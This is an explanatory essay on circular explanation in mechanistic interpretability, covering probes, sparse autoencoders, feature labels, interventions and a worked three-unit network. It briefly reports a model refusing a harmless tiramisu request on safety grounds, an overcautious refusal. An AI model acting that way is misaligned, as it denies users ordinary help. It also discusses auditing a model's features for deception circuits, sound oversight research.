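# When an explanation of a neural network is circular, and why recovered features often fail to explain

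## Circular explanation, and how features are recovered from a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining the numbers inside it. Engineers design the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows. Researchers therefore look inside the network for *features*, signals that seem to stand for something, and offer these as explanations of its behaviour.

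A language model is a network that continues whatever text it receives, so when given a paragraph of Arabic, it continues in Arabic. Suppose a researcher finds an internal signal that is strong on Arabic text and close to zero on everything else, and names it the Arabic feature. When asked how the network recognises Arabic, the researcher answers that its Arabic feature becomes active. This answer may be true but add nothing, because the researcher chose and named the signal for distinguishing Arabic from other text, which is the ability that needed explaining. Philosophers worried about explanations of this kind long before neural networks existed.

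### The sleeping virtue and the inner agent

In the closing scene of Molière's 1673 comedy *The Imaginary Invalid*, a doctor examining a candidate for the profession asks him why opium puts people to sleep. The candidate replies that it has a *virtus dormitiva*, a sleeping virtue, whose nature is to make the senses drowsy, and the chorus applauds him. Hutchison's *Dormitive virtues, scholastic qualities, and the new philosophies* connects the exchange with the late medieval doctrine of qualities, which Molière's contemporaries also objected to. "Dormitive virtue" has become the stock name for an explanation that renames an effect and presents the new name as the cause.

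The candidate's answer is true, and it tells us a little, since it places the cause in the opium rather than in, say, the wine the patient took with it. But it describes the virtue only by the sleep it produces. A chemist who isolates morphine and shows that it binds to receptors on nerve cells and quiets them can describe the cause independently of the sleep. She can identify the molecule without observing a sleeping patient, and she can predict that a drug which blocks the receptors will wake the patient. The candidate's formula also fits any effect, because we can always name a power to produce it. "It has a feature for that" can similarly be offered for any behaviour of a network, although the signal is a measured quantity and a search for it can fail.

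The homunculus regress (*homunculus* is Latin for "little man") repeats this fault over several steps. Suppose a theory holds that people see because their eyes deliver a picture to the brain, where an inner viewer looks at it. This leaves seeing unexplained, because the inner viewer also has to see. If a second viewer inside the first is used to explain how the first one sees, then the second viewer's sight needs explaining in the same way.

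The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *Brainstorms*, first published in 1978, answered that inner agents are harmless so long as each is less clever than the agent it helps to explain. He took AI programming as his model. A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English splits the job into smaller ones, such as recognising that a sentence is a question or telling its subject from its predicate, and assigns them to little men in a flow chart, such as evaluators, rememberers and overseers. The programmer then splits each job into simpler ones, until the remaining agents need only pick the larger of two numbers and are functionaries "who can be replaced by a machine". For Dennett, a theory can assume intelligent agents provisionally, as long as its lowest level requires no intelligence.

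If we explain how an agent finds the largest of eight numbers by saying that it consults an inner agent who can do the same thing, the explanation is circular. It makes progress if the agent instead gives four numbers to each of two inner agents and compares their answers, and each inner agent splits its four numbers into pairs in the same way. The task then reduces to seven comparisons of two numbers, none of which can find the largest of eight on its own. Dennett holds that an adequate analysis of intelligence must likewise break it into parts that are not intelligent, and he insists that this explains intelligence without explaining it away. By that standard, a complete explanation of how a network recognises Arabic would break the task into steps that do not themselves recognise Arabic.

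Dennett hedged the claim in two places. A running program proves that its own homunculi are gone, but in a footnote he concludes from this only that a machine can in principle have the capacity. Establishing how people manage the task takes further work. In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) still thought the strategy was basically right but gave up the picture of an orderly committee. He had come to believe that neurons compete with one another for energy and influence, and that he had stopped the regress at least one step too early.

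A trained network passes Dennett's test trivially, because it runs and everything in it reduces to elementary arithmetic. This does not discharge the Arabic feature, because the explanation that cites the feature includes none of the steps from the arithmetic to the feature. Critics have used the regress against features for this reason. Besides asking where an explanation stops, we can ask whether the parts it names cause the behaviour, and whether its terms come from anywhere other than the system under study.

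### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update from them and adds it. The list at any depth is therefore the starting list plus all the updates so far, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains.

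An *activation* is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one token of the input. We write it as h and its number of entries as d, which runs into the thousands in a large model. A *direction* is a fixed weighted combination of those entries. With h = (2, −1, 3) and weights (0.5, 0, 0.5), the result is 0.5·2 + 0·(−1) + 0.5·3 = 2.5, which measures how strongly the direction is present in h. Earlier researchers concentrated on individual neurons, hoping to find, for example, one that responded only to "blue". Neurons often turned out to respond to several apparently unrelated concepts, so researchers moved on to directions.

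The simplest way to find a direction for a given property is a *linear probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to read the property from activations. For Arabic, they collect some thousands of passages and mark each one as Arabic (y = 1) or not (y = 0). They run the network on the passages without altering it and save the activations at one layer. Then they fit weights w and a constant b so that

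p = σ(w·h + b)

comes out near 1 for the Arabic passages and near 0 for the rest. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the fitting lowers the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], which is large when the probe is confidently wrong. The last step is to measure accuracy on passages that played no part in the fitting.

Barez and colleagues describe a wave of such studies between 2016 and 2019, which looked for properties such as syntactic categories and semantic roles and found many kinds of information in activations. A probe can establish only that information is present. The researcher chose the property and supplied the right answers, and the network may never use the direction w. In the Arabic case, the probe is almost certain to succeed because the script is visible in the input and the early layers only have to pass it along.

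### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

*Superposition* is the hypothesis that a network encodes more features than its activations have entries by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions. Each neuron would then contribute to many features, which would explain why some neurons respond to unrelated things. Barez and colleagues caution that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, because such neurons can also arise when the activations have enough entries for every feature.

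If superposition holds, researchers have to separate the mixed directions. Probes do this poorly because each one finds only the property its maker chose to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate, smaller network that produces candidate directions without a list of properties chosen in advance. Researchers build one as follows.

1. They run the language model over a large body of text and record the activation h at one chosen place, token by token.
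2. An encoder computes z = ReLU(Wh + c), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z has m entries, usually several times as many as h.
3. A decoder computes a copy ĥ = Dz + b. It multiplies each of the m columns of D by the matching entry of z and adds up the results. Every column is a direction in activation space, and together the columns form the dictionary.
4. Training adjusts W, c, D and b to lower the average, over all the recorded activations, of the loss

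L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|).

The term ‖h − ĥ‖² is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The term in λ is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total size of the entries in z and so drives most of them to zero. λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reconstruction error. Penalizing the number of non-zero entries would be more direct, but that number changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Designers also fix every column of D at length 1, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns to compensate, without making z sparser. One common variant, the top-k SAE, keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero.

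This loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity, not readability. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) distinguish this objective from the recovery of any specified structure. Researchers hope that activations are sums of a few meaningful directions, in which case the dictionary with the lowest loss should also be readable.

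An SAE's loss can be lower when one column merges two properties that the network handles separately. Suppose an activation is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for Arabic and one for news reports. An SAE with a column for each reconstructs the activation exactly using two entries of size 1, for a penalty of 2λ. An SAE with a single column for "Arabic news report", halfway between them, also reconstructs it exactly, but uses one entry of size √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The merged column therefore gives a lower loss on texts that have both properties. The loss also leaves out the network's output, so an error along a direction that every later layer ignores adds as much to the loss as an equal error along a direction that those layers depend on.

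### Labels and interventions

An SAE's entries are numbered but have no descriptions. For example, entry 4,817 might have the value 6.2 on a particular token. To interpret an entry, researchers gather the inputs on which its value was largest, and a person or another language model reads them and writes a short description, called a *label*. If the top twenty passages are all in Arabic, the label will be something like "Arabic text". But the entry might also take middling values on Persian and Urdu, which use forms of the same script, and researchers would not see this from the top twenty passages. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a label as a hypothesis, and they class one that rests only on selected activating examples as weakly supported.

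Probes and labels both record what a signal correlates with. To find out whether the signal affects the output, researchers intervene by changing an internal state and observing what happens. *Ablation* sets a signal to zero, or to its average value, and measures how the output changes. *Patching* copies an internal state from a run on one input into a run on another, to see whether the output changes accordingly. *Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the activations during a run, to push the output towards whatever the direction supposedly represents.

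An SAE's reconstruction ĥ never exactly equals the original activation h, so an experimenter who replaces h with an edited reconstruction measures the combined effect of the edit and the reconstruction error. Lamsiyah and colleagues' remedy is to add only the decoded change to the original activation, h′ = h + D(z′ − z), which preserves the part of h that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

### Three meanings of "feature"

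Researchers use the word "feature" for three different things. An *input property* is a fact about the text, such as its being in Arabic, that would be true even if no network existed. A *direction* is a geometric object in the space of activations. There are infinitely many directions, and nearly all represent nothing. A *variable of the computation* is a quantity that later steps of the network use and that affects the output.

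Barez and colleagues offer a formal definition that combines these meanings. They define a feature for a concept as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation is "predictive of, and causally relevant to, the presence or expression of" that concept. This is demanding, and they regard existing methods as approximations to it. The definition still allows for different kinds of signal. Arabic can be present in a prompt without the model responding in Arabic, so one signal might qualify mainly through its link to the input and another through its effect on the output. A direction can also meet the definition without capturing everything about how the model represents a concept. Their example is a single direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, which may be only part of how the model represents refusal.

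In an ordinary write-up of the Arabic feature, the researcher starts with the SAE's entry 4,817 and its direction. The passages that activate it most are in Arabic, so the researcher labels it "Arabic text", which names an input property. The researcher then calls it "the model's Arabic feature" and writes that the model uses it to recognise Arabic, which is a claim about a variable of the computation. The change of subject is easy to miss because the noun stays the same. Yet all the evidence so far concerns a correlation between a direction and a property of texts, and the correlation would be just as good if every later layer ignored the direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues separate the corresponding claims for sentiment: a feature may predict a text's sentiment, be useful for steering sentiment, or mediate the model's own decision about sentiment, and each claim needs its own test.

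An ablation could supply part of what is missing. If the model starts continuing Arabic text in English once an experimenter removes the signal, then the output does depend on the signal, and the word "because" is partly justified. But the question was how the network recognises Arabic. Earlier layers have already distinguished Arabic from other text by the time the signal becomes active, so an explanation that starts with the signal assumes the recognition it was meant to explain, just as the inner viewer explanation does.

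The same finding can explain something if the question is different. Suppose a user writes in English, quotes one Arabic proverb, and gets a reply in Arabic. An experimenter finds that the proverb raised the Arabic signal, and that the reply comes out in English when she ablates that signal. This is a reasonable explanation of why this prompt produced a reply in Arabic, because she had identified the signal without reference to any such replies. Opium's sleeping virtue is similarly useful to a host who wants to know which dish put his guests to sleep, though not to someone who asks how opium works.

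## Three conditions on an explanation, worked on a network of three hidden units

An explanation of a network should meet three conditions. It is *terminating* if it ends in steps that do not themselves have the ability being explained. An explanation that stops at the Arabic feature fails this condition, because that feature already has the ability in question. An explanation is *causally grounded* if the parts it names produce the behaviour in the way it says. It is *independent* if its terms and tests come from somewhere other than the system under examination or the procedure that fitted the explanation. A network of three hidden units is enough to show that an explanation can meet one of these conditions and fail another.

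### Where the conditions come from

Termination is Dennett's requirement that inner agents become simpler until a machine could replace them. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set a similar requirement, that an explanation give a continuous chain from cause to effect with no unexplained gaps.

Causal grounding owes most to the philosopher James Woodward's 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his theory holds that a variable X causes a variable Y if and only if some intervention on X would change the value of Y. A good explanation therefore tells us what would have happened if things had been different. If someone's knee bumps a table and an ink bottle tips over, the bump explains the spill because the bottle would have stayed upright without it. Woodward (2000)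 adds that an explanation only has to describe correctly what would happen under an intervention, even if nobody can carry it out.

The change must also meet Hitchcock and Woodward's condition that an intervention may affect the outcome only through the variable it sets. Medical researchers try to meet this condition by, for example, giving the control group a placebo, since taking any pill might affect recovery. This is much easier with a neural network, because an experimenter can overwrite one number and leave every other number at that layer unchanged.

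Woodward's definition has also been called circular, because it defines causes by interventions, and to intervene is to cause a change. Woodward replies that we can know how an intervention acts on X without already knowing whether X affects Y. Interpretability researchers mostly need a method for testing causal claims, and the reviewer thinks this reply successfully defends the method, though not a theory of what those claims mean.

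The demand for independence has an older source. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) sets four conditions on a sound explanation. The description of the event must follow logically from the explanation. The explanation must contain general laws that the derivation needs. It must be testable by experiment or observation, at least in principle, and its sentences must be true.

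Hempel and Oppenheim used these conditions against biologists who explained life by an "entelechy", or vital force. These vitalists had no laws for how an entelechy acts and no way to test claims about it, even indirectly. Physicists can't see a gravitational field either, but they can test claims about it indirectly, and they have laws for its strength and for how bodies move in it. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that "explanatory power never resides in a concept". By the same reasoning, naming a feature explains nothing until someone adds how the signal arises or what later steps do with it.

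Testability in principle is a weak requirement, and for a network it helps to distinguish three stronger ones. The first is that an explanation must use *independent terms*, which have a meaning apart from the network's own responses. "The Arabic feature" fails this requirement if it means only "whatever becomes active on Arabic".

An *independent test* checks an explanation against something other than the material used to fit it. Hempel and Oppenheim were wary of motives ascribed to an agent after the action, because such motives are easy to invent and may predict nothing. They accepted a motive ascribed in hindsight if it was testable and came with suitable laws. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) likewise want the check on an explanation to stay separate from the explanation.

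An *independent explainer* is something other than the network itself. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) gives a reason to use one. When a language model explains its answer, it runs a new computation that starts from that answer and is not guaranteed to draw on whatever produced it. Suppose experimenters know that some factor changed the answer, but the model's explanation omits it. The new computation may not have used the factor, or it may have used the factor without the explanation mentioning it, and the transcript looks the same in both cases.

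### The network and its outputs

The network has three inputs, x1, x2 and x3, each of which is 0 or 1. Its hidden units are

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h3 = ReLU(x3)

and its output is y = h1 − 2h2. The output gives h3 a weight of zero. Below, a string such as 011 lists x1, x2 and x3 in that order, and a shorter string such as 01 lists only x1 and x2.

| Input | h1 | h2 | h3 | y |
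|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The ability that needs explaining is that the network outputs 1 when exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1. A weighted sum of the inputs can't do this, even with a constant added, because its outputs for 01 and 10 would have the same total as its outputs for 00 and 11. Here the totals are 2 and 0. The ReLU in h2 makes this possible by turning −1 into 0 when both inputs are 0. Without the ReLU, the output for 00 would be 2.

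### A probe, a feature and a label

Suppose a researcher can record and change the hidden units but does not yet know how the network works. She trains a linear probe to read x3 from them. With weights (0, 0, 20) and a constant of −10, the probe gives a probability of about 0.99995 when x3 is 1 and about 0.00005 when it is 0, so it is right on every input. Then she sets h3 to zero on all eight inputs, and the output column does not change. Setting h3 to 1,000 would not change it either. By Woodward's criterion, h3 is not a cause of the output, and an explanation of the output that cites h3 is false, however well the probe reads x3.

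Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, collect similar cases from real networks and from brains. Language models can encode linguistic properties that their task does not require. In human vision, researchers can decode an object's category from much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. In a large network, later components can partly compensate when an experimenter removes an earlier one, so an unchanged output does not prove that the removed component was unused. The small network has no later components to do this.

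The researcher's next candidate is the direction with weights (1, −2, 0), which gives f = h1 − 2h2. She calls it the "exactly one" feature because f is 1 on the four inputs where exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1, and 0 on the other four. Steering also works, since adding α times (1, −2, 0) to the hidden activation raises the output by α(1·1 + (−2)·(−2)) = 5α, so α = 0.2 turns an output of 0 into 1. On 000 the hidden activation becomes (0.2, −0.4, 0) and the output is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. The steering succeeds even though no input could have produced the −0.4, because a ReLU never returns a negative number.

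The feature therefore correlates perfectly with the property and has a real effect on the output. But saying that the network detects "exactly one" because its "exactly one" feature is active only restates the behaviour, since f is the same sum as y. The experiment could not have failed, because in any network whose output is a weighted sum of its hidden units, the direction with those weights matches the output perfectly and steers it. The same experiment would have succeeded on a network that recognised Arabic, without showing how the network did so.

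She could drop the name and say that the output is 1 because h1 − 2h2 is 1. Her terms would then be independent, because the weights, rather than the response, define the feature. But she still hasn't explained why this combination comes to 1 on just those inputs. Hempel and Oppenheim's four conditions, as first stated, do not rule out her explanation. "The output always equals f" is true and testable, and together with "f is 1 here" it entails that the output is 1. One could object only that a regularity in a single network is not a general law.

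A label can also fail on inputs outside the sample it was based on. Suppose she describes f from a sample of inputs, as researchers do with the entries of a sparse autoencoder, and her sample contains 00, 01 and 10 but not 11. The values of f on these inputs are 0, 1 and 1, so she labels f "x1 or x2". The label's terms are independent, since anyone can check whether x1 or x2 is 1 without running a network, and the label fits every example she has. On 11, however, it predicts 1 and f is 0. She could not have learned this from her sample, because "x1 or x2", "exactly one of x1 and x2" and "the number of ones among x1 and x2" all give 0, 1 and 1 on it.

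Testing the label on fresh inputs might not help. If x3 was 0 throughout her sample, she could try 001, 011 and 101, none of which she has seen before, and the label would be right on all three. She needs an input on which the candidate labels disagree. She can find one by asking Woodward's kind of question, such as what would happen to f if x1 stayed at 1 and x2 changed from 0 to 1. The label implies that f would stay at 1, but f drops to 0.

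*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, requires a mechanistic explanation to be localized, compositional, predictive on new examples and testable by interventions. It also treats every such explanation as relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples, so whether the label "x1 or x2" is adequate depends on which examples occur. If x1 meant that a passage was entirely in Arabic and x2 that it was entirely in Greek, 11 would never occur, and the label would be right about every case that did. A researcher who cared only about those passages could reasonably keep it. The label would still be wrong about what the network does with 11, which would matter if someone later used the two inputs for something else.

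### Accounts that terminate

A better explanation describes what the hidden units compute. The unit h1 counts how many of x1 and x2 are 1, and h2 is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The output is h1 minus twice h2, which keeps a count of 0 or 1 unchanged and turns a count of 2 into 0.

None of these steps can detect "exactly one" by itself. h2 is 0 on both 00 and 01, so it cannot distinguish them. h1 is 0, 1 and 2 on inputs with no ones, one and two, and no multiple of h1 plus a constant turns those values into 0, 1 and 0. The explanation therefore ends in a count, a threshold and a subtraction, and does not need a smaller "exactly one" detector inside any of them.

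The account also yields predictions about experiments the researcher did not use in writing it. If she holds h2 at 0 while the input is 11, the output should be the uncorrected count, 2. If she copies the value of h2 from a run on 11 into a run on 01, the output should be 1 − 2 = −1. Both predictions are correct. Hu and colleagues recommend this kind of test because an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. They ask researchers to state the operation they think a component performs, and to derive from it which quantities an intervention should change and which it should not. Neither result can be predicted from the bare name "exactly one", because it does not mention h2.

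"Counts" is slightly wrong. If x1 and x2 could both be 0.5, h1 and the output would both be 1, although neither input would be 1. "Adds" would cover that case too, and the two descriptions agree for inputs of 0 and 1.

A false account can also terminate. Suppose someone proposes that one unit detects x1 without x2, another detects x2 without x1, and the output adds the two results. Each step is simpler than the ability being explained, the terms are plain facts about the inputs, and the predicted output is right on all eight inputs. This account would be true of a network with the units ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1), but it is false of the present network. Here the hidden activation is (1, 0, 0) on both 010 and 100, so no unit responds to one of these inputs and not the other.

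This story terminates but isn't causally grounded. Anyone who knows what the network does can invent such a story without looking inside it. Dennett made a similar concession in his footnote about running programs. The "exactly one" feature does affect the output, but it doesn't give a terminating explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition excludes the invented story. They count an explanation of a network as mechanistic only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. An explanation is *model-level* if it concerns the network itself and not the software system around it, which includes tools and the method of choosing each word. It is *ontic* if its parts are real. They give the example of a pen that supposedly fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. This explanation gives a sequence of causes, but it isn't ontic because there is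 no aether. The invented story isn't ontic either, because the network does not contain the two detectors.

*Causal-mechanistic* means that the explanation goes through the process step by step. Saying that a cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms refers to real things but gives no steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also reject the statement that a metal rod expands when heated because all metals do. They require an explanation that describes how its atoms vibrate more vigorously and move further apart. Hempel and Oppenheim, by contrast, allowed an explanation to stop at a law. Their first example explains the movement of mercury in a thermometer by the laws of thermal expansion for mercury and glass. They accepted that one can go on to ask why a law holds, and answer with a more general law, but they did not require this of the original explanation.

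Naming the "exactly one" feature clearly fails the definition, because it leaves the steps from the inputs to the feature unexplained. The definition is less helpful with the label "x1 or x2", which is falsifiable and, on the input 11, false. Falsifiability requires only that a test could refute the label, not that anyone run the test, and a researcher who checks only her original examples will never discover that the label is false. An independent test is therefore a further requirement. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose more broadly that networks contain implicit explanations, a thesis they call the Explanatory View Hypothesis. They offer the definition as a test of which explanations count as mechanistic, and leave the question of what makes such an explanation good to later work.

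For any network and any input, we can write down every number the network computes to reach its output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this trace the "straightforward explanation" and observe that it is a formal proof that the network gives that output for that input. For the input 101, the trace runs as follows: x1 + x2 = 1, so h1 = 1; 1 − 1 = 0, so h2 = 0; x3 = 1, so h3 = 1; and y = 1 − 2·0 + 0·1 = 1. The trace ends in arithmetic, records the steps the network took, and was not fitted to anything, so it meets all three conditions. Termination alone is very easy to achieve, because such a trace exists for every output of every network before anyone has studied it.

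Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a trace is rarely a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. The trace for 101 lists h3 alongside h1, although h3 makes no difference, and it does not cover 110. Eight traces would cover every input here, but a network with thirty binary inputs would need more than a billion. The account based on counting covers all eight inputs in a sentence or two and leaves out h3. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with this kind of compression, but they warn that shortness is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original and not necessarily easier to understand. A short proof that covers many inputs at once would fall in between, and researchers working on compact proofs look for one.

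Woodward's theory does not obviously favour the shorter account. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that early versions of the theory can show that high-level explanations are causally relevant, but apparently cannot show that they are ever better than fine-grained ones. On those versions, causal information is valuable because it lets us answer questions about what would have happened otherwise. We can use the network's full list of weights to answer every such question that the counting account answers, and also to work out what would happen if both inputs were 0.5. Anyone who prefers the counting account must therefore appeal to something beyond the three conditions, such as the account's length or how they want to use it.

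## The case for explaining a network by its own variables

The counting account of the small network treated h1 and h2 as variables, describing what each one holds and how the output depends on it. Defenders of feature-based explanation want to do the same for language models. They deliberately take their terms from the model because they want to know which variables it computes with. Whether their explanations are circular depends on what they add to those terms.

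### The network as a compiled program

A programmer writes code with named variables, such as "price" or "total", and a compiler translates it into machine instructions without the names. Anyone who has only the instructions must reverse engineer the program to learn how it works. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, June 2022), an informal essay, compares interpretability research to this job. The network's parameters correspond to the instructions, its architecture to the processor, its activations to the memory, and its features to the variables.

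Olah argues that nobody can understand a language model by listing what it does with each input, because there are too many inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. Restricting the list to realistic inputs doesn't help much, because even natural images vary in a huge number of ways. Almost any object could enter a photograph from any side, for example. Programmers have the same problem with compiled programs, and they avoid it by reading the instructions, which are a finite description of what the program does with every input.

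But nobody can understand the instructions without knowing the variables. Olah's example is y = x + 5, which is meaningless unless you know what x and y are. A reverse engineer has to work out which stretches of memory form a single variable, and then what that variable holds. Likewise, a network's parameter only sets how strongly one activation affects a later one, so we can't interpret the parameter until we can interpret both activations. Olah concludes that finding and understanding the variables is arguably "the central task".

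On this view, an explanation of a network can use features taken from that network. A reverse engineer does the same with a program when she reports that it keeps its running total at a certain address. Her report isn't circular, because she can check it against the instructions that write to that address and read from it. Defenders of features therefore don't need terms that are independent of the network, as long as they have independent tests of their explanations.

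One weakness of the analogy is that a programmer chose the compiled program's variables, but nobody wrote the network, so its activations may not divide into variables at all. Olah assumes that they do. His reason for hope is that functions such as ReLU, which act on each neuron separately, encourage a network to use one neuron per feature, much as processors that operate on bytes encourage programmers to store one thing per byte. He acknowledges that many neurons don't fit this pattern.

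### A feature as something that would get its own neuron

If features are the variables, we need to know what counts as one. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied small networks that had to store several properties in fewer dimensions. The experimenters had invented the properties, so they knew what the features were. One network had two dimensions for five properties. When the properties were rarely absent, it stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

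Nobody has such a list for a language model, so Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. The first is any function of the input, but that makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second is any property that people can understand, but that excludes anything a network discovers before we do, such as a chemical structure that helps predict how proteins fold. The third, which they provisionally adopted, is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron to representing. They called this definition "slightly circular" but thought it avoided the problems of the other two, and they warned against settling on any definition too early.

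The definition becomes circular when we try to apply it. Suppose a neuron in a very large network responds only to Arabic text and Korean text. It could be dedicated to one property, "Arabic or Korean", or shared between two. To decide, we must already know which properties are features, and the definition was supposed to determine that.

This fault is less serious than the one in the sleeping virtue, because the definition also includes a claim about other networks. Elhage and colleagues count curve detectors as features because researchers find them across a range of vision models above some minimal size, which nobody could learn by naming a signal in a single network. But they admit in a footnote that the definition is unhelpful for features that researchers only hypothesise about or observe in superposition, which they call the much more common case. To apply it to an SAE's Arabic direction,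 a researcher would have to train a larger network, without knowing how large. If she found no Arabic neuron, she could always say that the network was still too small.

Later work removed one hope behind the definition, that each neuron would respond to a single feature once superposition was gone. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but individual neurons still responded to unrelated things. The paper explains why using a network with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four equally common features never occur together, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron turns on for only the first feature, the network predicts that feature's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ · ln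 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron turns on for the first two features, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so training favours the neuron that mixes features.

With four neurons, the network could give each feature its own neuron and bring the loss to zero, so the example doesn't refute a definition that concerns sufficiently large networks. But it led Bricken and colleagues to give up on building language models whose neurons each represent one feature. They instead used sparse autoencoders to look for the features after training.

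### Listing every feature

Elhage and colleagues wanted a definition because they hoped to show that a model will never behave in certain ways, such as deliberately deceiving people. Testers can't show this by trying inputs, because they can try only a tiny fraction of them. But if every computation in the model uses features, and researchers have the complete list, they can make statements about all of the model's behaviour by checking the features one at a time.

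Finding no "deceptive behavior" feature on the list would not be enough. A model that represents the world has to represent bad behavior too, since it could hardly follow a novel about a swindler otherwise. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggest a subtler claim, that none of the deception features takes part in certain *circuits*, which are groups of features and the weights that connect them. Even to check this claim, researchers would have to know what each feature is connected to, which a list of labels would not show.

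The list would also be very hard to compile. Elhage and colleagues expected to start from a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens and extract perhaps a thousand times as many features as neurons, without knowing the number in advance. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) repeated the proposal as a long-term goal but called it a "vague, highly speculative idea". The proposal also assumes that there is one list to find, which is doubtful if dictionaries trained on the same model differ.

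### Explanations already inside the network

The Explanatory View Hypothesis supports the same approach without relying on a particular definition of a feature. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for it from the fact that networks generalise. A network can only do well on new examples by using regularities in its training data. Someone who knows the equation of a pendulum and its starting position doesn't need a record of every later position. In the same way, a network that has learned a regularity can replace many stored answers with a short computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal description of these computations the network's *ur-explanation*, and they see the researcher's job as extracting it.

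An explanation can therefore be right or wrong about more than the network's output. It is *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate values also match the network's activations at each layer. The invented story about two detectors in the small network is only behaviourally faithful.

Every network computes its output through intermediate steps, so the claim that networks contain implicit explanations is a weak one on its own. For a network that has memorised a table of answers, the ur-explanation might be little more than the table. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks memorise, or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is a separate conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise. They think mechanistic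 interpretability is intractable if this conjecture is false.

### New words for machine concepts

Even if we can understand a network's variables, we may have no words for them. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. Hewitt and colleagues cite researchers who extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to four grandmasters who had each won a world title.

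Familiar words also encourage researchers to see what they expect. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would call what it represents sentiment_M, where M stands for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. On this account, the name "Arabic feature" implies too much about what the feature represents, and a new word would leave that open.

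Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it, using pairs of preferred and rejected responses. To learn the word good_M, they had Google's model Gemma write several responses to each instruction and score them itself, then trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. They later asked for fifty responses that were "extremely good_M" and fifty that were "extremely not good_M". Gemma scored the first group 3.8 out of 5 on average and the second 3.2.

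We can see from these scores that the word works, but we learn very little about what it means. Gemma supplied the responses, the training scores and the test scores, so good_M means only "what Gemma scores highly". We learn more from the responses. Gemma wrote an effusive recipe when asked for an extremely good_M tiramisu recipe, and refused on safety grounds when asked for an extremely not good_M one. The researchers also noticed that Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores. "Gemma gives effusive answers high scores and refusals low ones" is a claim that someone could check on new responses and find to be false.

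A new word only refers to a concept, without explaining it, if running the model is the only way to tell whether the word applies. A word is informative if a reader can use it to judge a new case without the model, or to predict something that wasn't part of its definition. A grandmaster who has learned one of AlphaZero's concepts can use it at the board without AlphaZero. Hewitt and colleagues write that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean understanding it, and that new words don't solve the problem of faithfulness. Words that only refer can still be useful. A user could ask for good_M answers that are short, for example, and check whether the answers are good and short.

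*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) goes further by asking models to describe their new words. One word, trained to produce wrong answers, started from the embedding of the ordinary word "single". When the researchers asked the model what kind of responses the new word stood for, it mentioned incorrect answers. Some questions produced nothing useful for some words, so the researchers had a second model, Gemini, summarise the replies to a whole questionnaire. A description in ordinary language can at least be wrong, and one could test it by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word and comparing the responses.

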